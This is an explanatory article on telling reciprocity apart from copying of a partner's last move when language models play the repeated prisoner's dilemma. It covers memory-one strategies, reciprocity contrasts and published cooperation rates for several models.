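# Telling reciprocity apart from imitation of a partner's last move in language models

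## What do reciprocity and imitation mean, and how does a language model play these games?

Reciprocity means helping others because they helped, and withholding help because they didn't. Imitation means doing what someone else has just done. The two usually look different in daily life, since people rarely return a favour with the same favour. They can look identical in the games researchers use to study cooperation, because each player has only two moves and the way to return a kind move is to make the same move. This has become a practical problem now that researchers give these games to large language models, which are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time.

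A prompt used by Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, shows why reciprocity is hard to tell apart from imitation. It states that the model is interacting with another agent over several rounds, that both must pick option L or option R without knowing the other's choice, and how many points each combination earns. It then gives the result of the previous round and asks for a single character. Suppose the prompt states that the model chose R and the other agent chose L, so that the model got 5 points and the other agent got 0, and the model answers L. This answer is consistent with the model repaying the other agent's generosity, trying to start a profitable run of cooperation, or repeating the letter that came after the words "the other agent chose".

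### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

The game in that prompt is a prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (L) or defect (R). With the standard payoffs, which Pal and colleagues used, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Other numbers also work, as long as defecting against a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then cooperating against a defector.

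In the one-shot game, the players meet once. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Both players would earn more if both cooperated.

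The donation game is a simpler version in which the help is easier to see. As Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe (2023), in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, define it, a player who cooperates pays a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) sets the cost at 1. With a benefit of 3, the player in the rows below earns:

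| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 − 1 = 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

These payoffs have the same order as before (3, 2, 0, −1), so this too is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating always lowers the player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 3. Under the standard payoffs, both amounts depend on the partner's move. Cooperating lowers the player's score by 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, and it raises the partner's score by 3 points if the partner cooperates and 4 if the partner defects. The fixed size of the favour in the donation game makes it easier to test whether a player's response follows the help it received.

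When the game is repeated, even a purely selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability δ, so that the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, and the partner cooperates first and then repeats the player's last move. A player who always defects earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. A player who always cooperates earns 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − δ) on average over the whole game, which is more than 3 if δ is above 1/3. For any cost c and benefit b, the threshold is c/b, which Glynatsi and colleagues also derive as the minimum for stable cooperation when players compare their average payoffs.

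That reason weakens if all the players know which round is the last. Nothing follows the last round, so a selfish player defects in it. A player who expects this has no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first (game theorists call this backward induction). A model therefore faces a different problem when the prompt mentions "several rounds" than when it announces exactly ten, even if the prompts are otherwise identical.

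### Tit-for-tat and memory-one strategies

The partner in the calculation above plays tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then plays whatever the other player played in the previous round. Tit-for-tat belongs to a larger family, the memory-one strategies, which take account of the previous round and nothing earlier. Five probabilities describe any member of the family:

(p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD)

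p0 is the probability of cooperating in the first round. The other four are the probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, with the player's own move written first. So pDC is the probability of cooperating after defecting against a partner who cooperated, which is the situation in the opening example. Pal and colleagues list the best-known members of the family.

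| Strategy | Five probabilities | What the player does |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | (1; 1, 1, 1, 1) | Cooperates whatever happened |
| Always defect | (0; 0, 0, 0, 0) | Defects whatever happened |
| Tit-for-tat | (1; 1, 0, 1, 0) | Repeats the partner's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | (1; 1, q, 1, q), q small | As tit-for-tat, but sometimes overlooks a defection |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) | Keeps its move after a good payoff, changes it after a bad one |
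| Grim trigger | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperates only as long as both players have done so |
| Forgiver | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | Defects only after cooperating with a partner who defected |

Some authors describe a strategy with fewer numbers. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, leaves out the first-round probability because he studies endless games with occasional errors, where the opening move has no lasting effect on the average payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues work mainly with reactive strategies, which ignore the player's own last move and so need only three probabilities. Tit-for-tat is reactive, but win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the player's own last move. The two strategies differ only after the player has defected against a cooperator and after both players have defected.

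A set of five probabilities describes what a player does, but not why. Glynatsi and colleagues describe tit-for-tat as copying the co-player's previous action, and they study it as a form of reciprocity. Evolutionary game theorists can treat it as both because they study which rules earn enough to spread through a population, and what goes on inside the player makes no difference to that. It does matter for predicting the player's behaviour in a changed game, because a rule for returning help and a rule for repeating moves give the same five numbers in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma but can lead to different behaviour in other games. Mirroring here means only that a player's move matches the partner's previous move, whatever the cause.

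### Reciprocity, strategic cooperation and copying

Sobel's (2005) survey of the economic literature, *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, describes reciprocity as a tendency to answer perceived kindness with kindness and perceived meanness with meanness. Sobel distinguishes two things that are often called reciprocity. A person with intrinsic reciprocity will give up something of their own to reward a kind act or punish an unkind one. A person with instrumental reciprocity answers kindness with kindness to keep a profitable relationship going or build a useful reputation. Strategic cooperation is a clearer name for this instrumental behaviour. A strategic cooperator cares about the partner's past conduct only as a guide to what the partner will do next.

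Sobel gives the example of an executive, Paul, who sabotages his company's files after his boss, Marsha, dismisses him when business turns bad. He had worked there for more than ten years. If Paul does this to influence how others will treat him in future, his age should matter, since an older man has fewer working years left in which to benefit. It may also matter whether people know who did it. If he is retaliating for an injury, it should matter whether Marsha had any choice, whether she warned him, and whether she rewarded his years of service. Sobel cautions that a supporter of almost any approach can construct a story that fits a single observation. The explanations can be told apart only when circumstances change and each predicts something different.

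Reciprocity comes in two forms. Outcome-based reciprocity responds to the benefit or harm received, whether or not anybody intended it. Intention-based reciprocity responds to what the partner chose, given the alternatives. *Why social preferences matter* (2002) treats the perceived kindness of an act as depending on both its consequences and the intention behind it, and judges the intention by comparing the resulting payoffs with the other possible payoffs. In the donation game, if a partner freely gives up 1 point so that the player gets 3, the player has a reason to reciprocate under either form. If a coin toss makes that move for the partner, a player with outcome-based reciprocity still has a reason to reciprocate, but one with intention-based reciprocity does not, because the partner didn't choose to give.

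Neither form of reciprocity relies on a future reward, and *Why social preferences matter* treats this as a fundamental difference from cooperation in repeated games. In the last round of a game, with no further contact and no reputation at stake, a reciprocator still has a reason to repay a kind partner, while a strategic cooperator does not.

A last-move copier produces the same move or label that its partner produced last, regardless of whom the move helps or harms. It needs no information about payoffs, and would keep repeating L even if L began to hurt the partner. Copying is also narrower than conformity, which is doing what others do even when their behaviour has no effect on one's own payoff. People conform to crowds of strangers, while a last-move copier needs only its partner's latest move.

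These definitions must be applied to a language model with some care, because the model receives no benefit in the ordinary sense. Human subjects usually play for money. When Gao and Raffo (2026) imitated a human experiment in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, they left out the conversion of points into currency because they reasoned that a model needs no incentive. The benefit a model receives is a sentence in a prompt. Researchers can instead test whether the model's answer depends on the stated benefit, the stated choice, the prospect of further rounds, or the letter.

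### How a model is prompted to play

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, set out a procedure that later studies have largely kept. The researchers put the table of payoffs into sentences, add a history of the game so far and a question asking for the next move, and submit the whole text to the model. The other player may be a second model, prompted the same way, or a simple program such as tit-for-tat. After both players move, the researchers calculate the scores, add the round to each player's history and submit the longer text. The model retains nothing between requests, so its only record of the partner's moves is the history in the prompt.

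The model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a single letter. It assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, and the researchers read it as a move, with L for cooperation and R for defection. Models sometimes produce something else. Gao and Raffo asked for exactly one character, B for blue or Y for yellow, and repeated the question until they got one of those letters.

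The same model could look rigid in one study and changeable in another, depending on the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks the token. Suppose the model gives L a probability of 0.6 and R a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the answer will be L about 60 times in 100. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most probable token, so the answer should be L practically every time, just as it would be if the probability of L were 0.99. Akata and colleagues used a temperature of 0, as did Pal and colleagues for four of their five models. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used a temperature of 1.

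Affonso also let the models write out their reasoning along with the choice, whereas Pal and colleagues told them to give only the character and no explanation. A model may reach its choice differently when it first writes a page of argument about payoffs than when it answers at once.

Researchers also differ in where they get the history of play. In live play, the history builds up from both players' moves, and some outcomes may hardly occur. If two players always cooperate, for example, researchers can't see how either would react to a defection. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the previous round themselves. They presented each of its four possible outcomes, as well as a first-round prompt, and asked for a move fifty times in each of the five situations to estimate all five probabilities. The drawback is that the partner in these prompts is invented.

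Most studies avoid the words "cooperate" and "defect", which could prompt a model to recall what it has read about the game. Akata and colleagues called the options F and J. Affonso drew each trial's labels from six pairs of letters and shuffled the order of the options, so that a bias towards one letter or towards the first option would average out. These steps don't separate copying from reciprocity, because both players use the same labels with the same meaning within a trial. If J means cooperate, a model that repeats its partner's J is also returning its partner's cooperation.

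### In-context learning and repeated labels

Playing a game does not change a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The model learns about its partner only from the prompt. This is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to a task using examples in its prompt. For example, a model given a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the next word without being told to. This ability comes from training on next-token prediction, because detecting a pattern in a passage and continuing it improves the model's predictions.

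The history of a repeated game is highly repetitive text. In Gao and Raffo's fixed-partner games, which ran to 100 rounds, the last prompt held 99 earlier rounds and so 198 recorded choices, all of them blue or yellow. If most of them are blue, a good text predictor could give blue a high probability from the pattern alone, without using the payoffs. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that the probability a model gives to a repeated sequence rises with each repetition, both in natural text and in prompts built for in-context learning. That study examined looping text, not games, so it makes copying in a game history plausible but doesn't show that it happens. One possible mechanism is the induction head, a network component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely.

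A model may continue one of several patterns in the record of the game. It may continue its own column and repeat its own move, or it may copy the latest entry in the partner's column. If the model's earlier moves happened to match the partner's moves from the round before, each new round adds another example of matching, and in-context learning could extend that pattern for the rest of the game regardless of the payoffs.

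Researchers can word the prompt to discourage copying. Gao and Raffo labelled their history "for reference only, not a rule to follow", but this instruction cannot show whether the model complied. Having the model write out its reasoning doesn't prevent copying either. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) documents that models that reason before answering also transcribe long stretches of their prompts. Showing only one earlier round, as Pal and colleagues did in their main experiment, removes the long run of repeated labels but still leaves the partner's last letter in the prompt, a few lines above the question.

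## Why do a reciprocator and a copier make the same moves?

Unlike a last-move copier, a reciprocator needs to know what the partner's last move did to it, and which of its own moves would do the same for the partner. Two functions express the difference:

Copier: C(ℓ) = ℓ

Reciprocator: R(ℓ) = the label m for which h(m) = g(ℓ)

Here ℓ is the partner's last label, g(ℓ) is the number of points the partner's move gave the player, and h(m) is the number of points the player's move m would give the partner. This is the simplest form of outcome-based reciprocity, in which the player gives back as many points as it received.

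In the donation game with a benefit of 3, the rules give these answers:

| Partner's last move | Points it gave the player | Copier plays | Player's move that gives the partner the same | Reciprocator plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | L | L | L |
| R | 0 | R | R | R |

The reciprocator and the copier make the same moves because the game meets three conditions. Both players have the same two actions, each label means the same action for both, and the payoffs are mirrored, so an action has the same effect on the partner whichever player takes it. This makes g and h the same function. As long as the two actions have different effects, the only label m that satisfies h(m) = g(ℓ) is ℓ itself, so R is the same function as C. The standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs complicate this slightly, because the size of the favour depends on what the other player does. But L is always the more helpful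 move, so a reciprocator that answers the more helpful move with the more helpful move still repeats the label.

More data of this kind cannot tell the two rules apart. Observations favour one hypothesis over another only to the extent that they are more probable under it. Here each possible history has the same probability under both rules, so the ratio of those probabilities stays at 1 however many rounds are played. Occasional mistakes make no difference if both rules make them at the same rate. The first round doesn't help either, since there is nothing yet to copy or repay. Affonso classes Claude Opus 4.6 as a "strict reciprocator", with cooperation rates of 92.8% after a partner's cooperation and 4.5% after a defection, but a copier that made occasional mistakes would produce much the same rates.

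A test can separate the two rules only if it breaks one of the three conditions or changes one of the assumptions behind them. Those assumptions are that the partner chose the move and that the reply goes to the partner who made it.

| Kind of test | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Reversed labels | The same label no longer means the same action for both players |
| Different roles or payoffs | The players have different actions, or the same action has different effects |
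| Moves set by chance | The partner no longer chooses the move; all three conditions still hold |
| Several partners | The latest move on record may come from someone other than the partner who will receive the reply |
| Third parties | The player can help only someone who has not helped it |

Choosing the partner's move by coin toss can reveal intention-based reciprocity, but it cannot separate copying from outcome-based reciprocity, because both rules still give L after the partner plays L.

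### Repeating a token, an action or an effect

"Copying" can mean several things. Researchers in robotics had to separate them early, because a robot rarely has the same body as the person it imitates. Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2006), in *Action, State and Effect Metrics for Robot Imitation*, distinguish matching a demonstrator's movements, matching the postures those movements lead to, and matching the effect on objects in the world. The imitator also has to work out which of its own actions corresponds to the one it saw. They call this the correspondence problem. In one of their examples, a dolphin uses its tail to toss a ball back to a person who threw it with both arms.

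Games played in text need a lower level as well, because a language model can repeat a piece of text without connecting it to any action. This gives three levels of imitation: repeating a token, repeating an action, and reproducing an effect on the other player. Suppose the partner chose option L, "send your parcel", and this gave the player 3 points. The player has a different list of options:

| Player's option | Effect on the partner | Who chooses it |
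|---|---|---|
| L: keep your parcel | None | A player that repeats the token |
| R: send your parcel | Loses 1 point in delivery charges | A player that repeats the action |
| S: pay your partner's bill | Gains 3 points | A player that reproduces the effect |

To repeat the action, a model must recognize that L meant sending a parcel and find the letter that now stands for it. To reproduce the effect, it must also use the payoffs. Repeating the token or the action counts as last-move copying, because neither depends on whom the move helps. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, there is no correspondence problem, and the same letter reproduces the token, the action and the effect.

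Even "the same effect" can be ambiguous. Alissandrakis and colleagues show that when the imitator's object starts in a different place from the demonstrator's, moving it the same distance and moving it to the same final position are different tasks. Similarly, if a partner with 4 points gives away 3, a player with 20 could match the amount by giving 3 or the share by giving 15.

### Agents trained to imitate niceness

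Before language models became the usual subjects of these experiments, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind built reciprocity by having agents imitate the effects of a partner's behavior. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), they used reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They wanted to extend tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating takes a long series of movements rather than a single button press.

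They trained two kinds of agent together. An "innovator" learned only from its own score. An "imitator" received its score plus an extra reward for being about as nice to the innovator as the innovator was to it:

extra reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

N is an agent's niceness, a running total in which recent actions count for more. The niceness of one action is Q − V, where V is the future score the imitator could expect before the innovator acted and Q is the score it could expect given that action. An action that leaves the imitator worse off than expected has negative niceness. A neural network learned these values from experience in one version of the method, while in the other the researchers specified by hand what counted as nice, such as removing waste from a river.

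They used three games:

- In Coins, two players collect coins of two colours on a small grid. Any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points.
- In Cleanup, five players collect apples, which grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river.
- In Harvest, five players collect apples that grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, and never grow back once a patch is bare.

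The five-player games had one innovator and four imitators. In all three games, groups with imitators earned more than groups of selfish agents. In Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river, and several imitators joined in. When the researchers let copies of a trained innovator keep learning without imitators, the copies soon stopped contributing. The results in Coins were weaker than those of an earlier method, which first trained one cooperative and one defecting policy and then switched between them. Eccles and colleagues suggest that the earlier method's sharper response was easier for the other agent to learn from.

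They also tested whether lower-level copying would be enough. The full imitator included a small penalty for behaving very differently from the innovator, because the niceness network gave poor estimates for actions the innovator rarely took. With this penalty alone, and no reward for matching niceness, the group in Cleanup did no better than selfish agents. This does not show that copying the last move would fail. The penalty led the imitator to pick up the innovator's general habits over many episodes rather than respond to its latest action in the next round, as a last-move copier does.

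The method also depends on the symmetry that makes copying and reciprocity hard to separate. The network learned how the innovator's actions affected the imitator, and the researchers used it to judge how the imitator's actions affected the innovator. That works only if both agents have the same actions and payoffs. In Coins, taking a red coin is harmless when the red player does it but harmful when the blue player does, so the researchers swapped the colours in what the innovator saw. They state that the approach does not apply to asymmetric games.

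### Is imitating an effect the same as reciprocity?

An agent that gives its partner what the partner gave it follows the function R from the start of this section. In a game where two players can affect only each other, and effects are measured in points, imitation of effects and outcome-based reciprocity are the same rule. A player's moves in that game therefore can't show whether it is matching its partner or repaying it.

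An imitator of effects and an outcome-based reciprocator can behave differently when the partner's move affects someone else. Suppose the partner gives 3 points to a third player, Carol, and nothing to the player. An imitator can reproduce the 3-point gift, but a reciprocator has received nothing to return. Reciprocity requires that the player received the benefit and that the return goes to whoever provided it.

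Returning something in kind also differs from returning its value. The encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of* describes the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's 1960 account, in which people can exchange quite different goods or services as long as they regard them as equal in value. Somebody who imitated concrete effects would return a lift to the airport with another lift to the airport, even if the other person didn't need one. Games that award both players points hide this difference.

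It might seem that only a reciprocator can consider a debt settled. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built agents that keep such an account and have no instruction to match anyone's behaviour. The balance rises with the help an agent receives and falls with the help it gives. In each round the agent earns an extra reward:

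extra reward = balance before the round × help given in the round

Harm counts as negative help, so an agent with a negative balance earns the reward by doing harm. In a simplified case, a partner gives 3 points once and then nothing, and the player can return only 1 point a round. An agent that imitates the effect of the partner's last move gives 1 point and stops, while an agent that tracks the balance gives 1 point a round for three rounds. However, the imitators that Eccles and colleagues trained also compared running totals, so they would tend to keep giving too. The example can therefore show whether an agent has a short or long memory, but not whether it is imitating or repaying.

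How help is defined matters more. Zhou and colleagues measure it against what the other agent would be expected to do, and this had an odd result in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their agent first learned to play something like tit-for-tat, and its partner learned to cooperate. Then the agent began to defect, was drawn back to cooperation, and repeated the cycle. Their explanation is that once the partner cooperated predictably, its cooperation matched the expected level and stopped counting as help. A last-move copier would never defect against a partner who always cooperates.

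*Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take* describes five experiments with a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide something and the other has no say. Participants repaid giving in like measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even when the two led to identical outcomes. Someone who only imitated effects, or who reciprocated based only on outcomes, would have responded to both in the same way.

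In tests on language models, an agent that returns to its partner the benefit it received can reasonably count as an outcome-based reciprocator, even if "imitation" also describes its behavior. Such an agent has to use the payoffs and track who helped whom. It is more useful to distinguish this agent from one that repeats a label or an action.

### When copying is a good strategy

A player with no interest in kindness may still have good reason to copy its partner's last move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes experiments with LOLA, a learning method in which each agent accounts for how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, independently trained agents kept defecting, while LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat without being told to copy.

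Copying can also protect a player from exploitation. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) studied this in *Unbeatable Imitation* after an experiment in which people played a market game against computer programs. On average, the people easily beat every program except one, which copied whichever player had done better in the previous round.

The reason is easiest to see in the prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. An opponent who knows she faces a tit-for-tat player can defect while he cooperates, and so lead by 5 points to 0. He defects in the next round. If she keeps defecting, both earn 1 point per round and her lead stays at 5. To get him to cooperate again, she must first cooperate while he defects, which gives him 5 points and her none, erasing her lead. However often she repeats this, she is never more than 5 points ahead.

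Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, extend this to games with more actions. They call a rule "essentially unbeatable" if no opponent can ever build up a total lead larger than the biggest lead available in a single round. Tit-for-tat has this property in a symmetric two-player game if and only if each action x can be given a strength f(x), such that playing x against y puts a player ahead by f(x) − f(y) in that round. (In the prisoner's dilemma above, f(L) = 0 and f(R) = 5.) Game theorists know these as exact potential games. If the opponent plays x₀, x₁, …, x_T and the copier starts with y₀ and then repeats her moves one round late, her total lead is:

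[f(x₀) − f(y₀)] + [f(x₁) − f(x₀)] + … + [f(x_T) − f(x_{T−1})] = f(x_T) − f(y₀)

All the moves cancel except her last and his first, and the difference in strength between those two cannot exceed the largest lead possible in one round. Every symmetric game with two actions has such strengths, as do many public goods and shared-resource games.

The protection fails when the actions have no consistent order of strength. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that the copier will repeat her last move can win every round by choosing the move that beats it. A player who copies only after being beaten sometimes does better. In a three-action game from Duersch and colleagues, the opponent gains a net 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds, but cannot do this to the more selective copier.

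"Unbeatable" here refers only to the gap between the two scores. Two tit-for-tat players who both start by defecting each earn 1 point every round instead of the 3 they could have earned by cooperating, yet neither is beaten. Always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is also unbeatable. The theory therefore explains how copying can survive among determined competitors, but it does not imply that the copier is cooperative. It also explains why a copier need not be confused about the game, because copying keeps a cleverer opponent from getting far ahead even though it requires no calculation of payoffs.

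Whether copying protects a player depends on whom she copies. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, studies a player who copies somebody in the same role in another group. In his example, Alice sets her firm's production of apple juice by copying Bob, a colleague who sets its production of orange juice. They face different competitors, so Bob may earn more from the same quantity, and Alice can keep copying him and earning less indefinitely. Ueda proves that she is safe only if the payoff from each action does not depend on what the competitors do, which he calls "almost nonsense situations". Exploring at random whenever she falls behind helps, but she is still safe only if one action guarantees the highest payoff whatever the others do. Bob loses nothing when Alice copies him, whereas an opponent who defects against a tit-for-tat player faces a defection in the next round.

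## What do current models' reactions to the last round show?

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma cannot distinguish a simple reciprocator from a model that copies its partner's last move. It can still show how closely a model follows that move, and whether the model responds to its partner at all.

### The reciprocity index

The simplest measure is the reciprocity index:

reciprocity index = P(C|C) − P(C|D)

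P(C|C) is how often a model cooperates when its partner cooperated in the previous round, and P(C|D) is how often it cooperates when its partner defected. The index is 100 percentage points for a model that always repeats its partner's move and 0 for one that cooperates equally often in both cases.

Affonso calculated the index for 25 models from seven developers. The figures combine results from ten games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games (in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund), and three other group dilemmas. The prompt gave the number of rounds and the full history.

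Every model played against fixed programs. The prisoner's dilemma used 13 of them, including always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a random player and a program that did the opposite of the model's last move. Nine of the more advanced models played only against the fixed programs, once in each game. The other 16 also played against one another and against copies of themselves, with five trials for each pairing.

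| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Index (points) | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 | Programs |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 | Programs and models |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 70.7 | Programs |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 60.0 | Programs |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 48.9 | Programs and models |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 | Programs and models |
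| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 | Programs and models |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 | Programs and models |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from 648 pairs of consecutive rounds. In 179 of those pairs, the partner defected in the first round, and the model cooperated after about eight of these defections.

A high index doesn't show whether a model is being kind or copying, because it measures only how often the two moves match. It is also unclear whether the letter for cooperating stayed the same across rounds in these prompts. According to Affonso's notes, it could change, but it stays the same in the example prompt. If it did change, a model that repeated its partner's letter would not get a high index, though one that repeated its partner's action still would.

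The index can also be high when a model does not respond to its partner at all. Suppose a model plays two ten-round games against tit-for-tat and, for reasons unrelated to its partner, cooperates throughout the first and defects throughout the second. In the first game, the partner always cooperates, which gives nine cases of cooperation after cooperation. In the second, the partner cooperates once and then defects, which gives one case of defection after cooperation and eight of defection after defection. P(C|C) is therefore 9/10, P(C|D) is 0, and the index is 90 points. The model appears to be copying its partner because tit-for-tat is copying the model.

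### Separating the partner's move from the model's own

A better measure takes account of the model's own previous move as well. This requires the four probabilities from the memory-one strategies: pCC, pCD, pDC and pDD, with the model's own move written first. Three differences between averages summarize them:

reciprocity contrast = (pCC + pDC)/2 − (pCD + pDD)/2

persistence = (pCC + pCD)/2 − (pDC + pDD)/2

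matching = (pCC + pDD)/2 − (pCD + pDC)/2

The reciprocity contrast compares the two situations in which the partner cooperated to the two in which the partner defected. In each pair, the model itself had cooperated in one situation and defected in the other, so the effect of its own move balances out. The persistence contrast makes the same comparison for the model's own previous move. The matching contrast compares rounds in which both players made the same move to rounds in which they made different moves. Together, the three contrasts and the average of the four probabilities contain the same information as the four probabilities themselves.

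| Rule | Reciprocity contrast | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, or last-move copying | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat own last move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always cooperate, or always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Forgiver | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The contrasts can distinguish rules that have the same index. For example, tit-for-tat and grim trigger both have an index of 100 points against one partner who always cooperates and another who always defects. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated after a partner's defection, but strict tit-for-tat never cooperates then either. The two rules differ only after a round in which the player defected and the partner cooperated, when tit-for-tat returns to cooperation and grim trigger keeps defecting.

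The reciprocity contrast is meant to detect reciprocity, but it measures only the effect of the partner's last move, so a model that only copies that move gets the highest possible score.

It might seem simpler to compare only the two situations in which the players made different moves, pCD and pDC. However, this difference mixes two of the contrasts:

persistence − reciprocity contrast

= ½(pCC + pCD − pDC − pDD) − ½(pCC + pDC − pCD − pDD)

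= pCD − pDC

A model whose persistence is larger than its reciprocity contrast will cooperate more often after being exploited than after exploiting its partner, even if it responds positively to its partner's cooperation.

### Models playing against copies of themselves

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, measured the three contrasts in 10,000 dyads. Each dyad was one ten-round game between two copies of the same model, for 200,000 decisions in total. The prompt described a criminal interrogation in which the players had to keep their penalties low, with Option A for defecting and Option B for cooperating. It stated the number of rounds and included the full history. The researchers used five languages and ten sizes of penalty. They also told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, without telling the other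 agent.

| Model | Reciprocity contrast | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.172 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.020 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.085 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.007 |

Persistence was larger than the reciprocity contrast in all five models. The margin was small for Claude, at 0.046 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.092, with matching games grouped together). Qwen's reciprocity contrast was negative, meaning it cooperated slightly less often after its partner had cooperated. Neither copying nor repaying the partner would produce that result on its own.

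Claude has the highest reciprocity contrast of the five models, but its persistence is about 0.05 higher still, so it cooperated slightly more often after being exploited than after exploiting its partner. Comparing only those two situations is a risky shortcut, because it might lead someone to conclude that Claude rewards defection. Han and colleagues warn that this mistake is common in the literature.

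The high persistence could come from pooling games with different instructions rather than from models reacting to their own last moves. Suppose a model ignores the history and cooperates 90% of the time when told it is cooperative and 10% of the time when told it is selfish. If there are equal numbers of both games, 90% of the rounds in which it cooperates come from games with the cooperative instruction. The model will therefore cooperate in 82% of rounds that follow its own cooperation and, by the same reasoning, in 18% of rounds that follow its own defection, which gives a persistence of 0.64.

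This could explain much of the result for Qwen, which had the highest persistence and responded very strongly to the persona, though in an unexpected direction. It cooperated less often when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish, by 91 percentage points at the two smallest penalty sizes and by 68 points at the larger sizes.

Some of the persistence may be real, but a model may still be copying in a broader sense, by continuing the pattern of its own past moves in the record. The contrast between reciprocity and imitation concerns only the partner's moves.

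### Five models given the same four histories

The prompts in Pal and colleagues' main experiment avoid the problem of mixed instructions. They contained no persona, and every model faced each of the four possible outcomes equally often. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated by answering L, and the contrasts calculated from those counts. In each outcome label, the model's own move comes first, so LR means it cooperated and its partner defected.

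| Model | LL | LR | RL | RR | Reciprocity contrast | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | 0.27 | −0.27 | 0.73 |
| Pure last-move copier | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

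For Llama, the four probabilities of cooperating are 1, 0.26, 0.98 and 0.56. They average 0.99 after its partner's L and 0.41 after its partner's R, so the reciprocity contrast is 0.58. They average 0.63 after its own L and 0.77 after its own R, so persistence is −0.14. They average 0.78 after both players made the same move and 0.62 after they made different moves, so matching is 0.16.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o have the same reciprocity contrast, but their persistence has opposite signs because Claude's answers match the Forgiver strategy and GPT-4o's match grim trigger. After defecting against a partner who cooperated, Claude always returned to cooperation and GPT-4o never did. Claude also cooperated after both players had defected, while GPT-4o kept defecting.

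These results rule out pure last-move copying as an explanation of the models' answers to these prompts. Claude and GPT-5 answered L all 50 times after mutual defection, when the partner's last letter was R. GPT-4o answered R all 50 times after its partner's L if its own last move had been R, and Gemini did so 49 times. Llama came closest to copying, but it still answered L in 41 of the 100 cases in which its partner had played R. (The exclusion applies only to these prompts: with payoffs that removed the dilemma, Claude gave exactly a copier's answers.)

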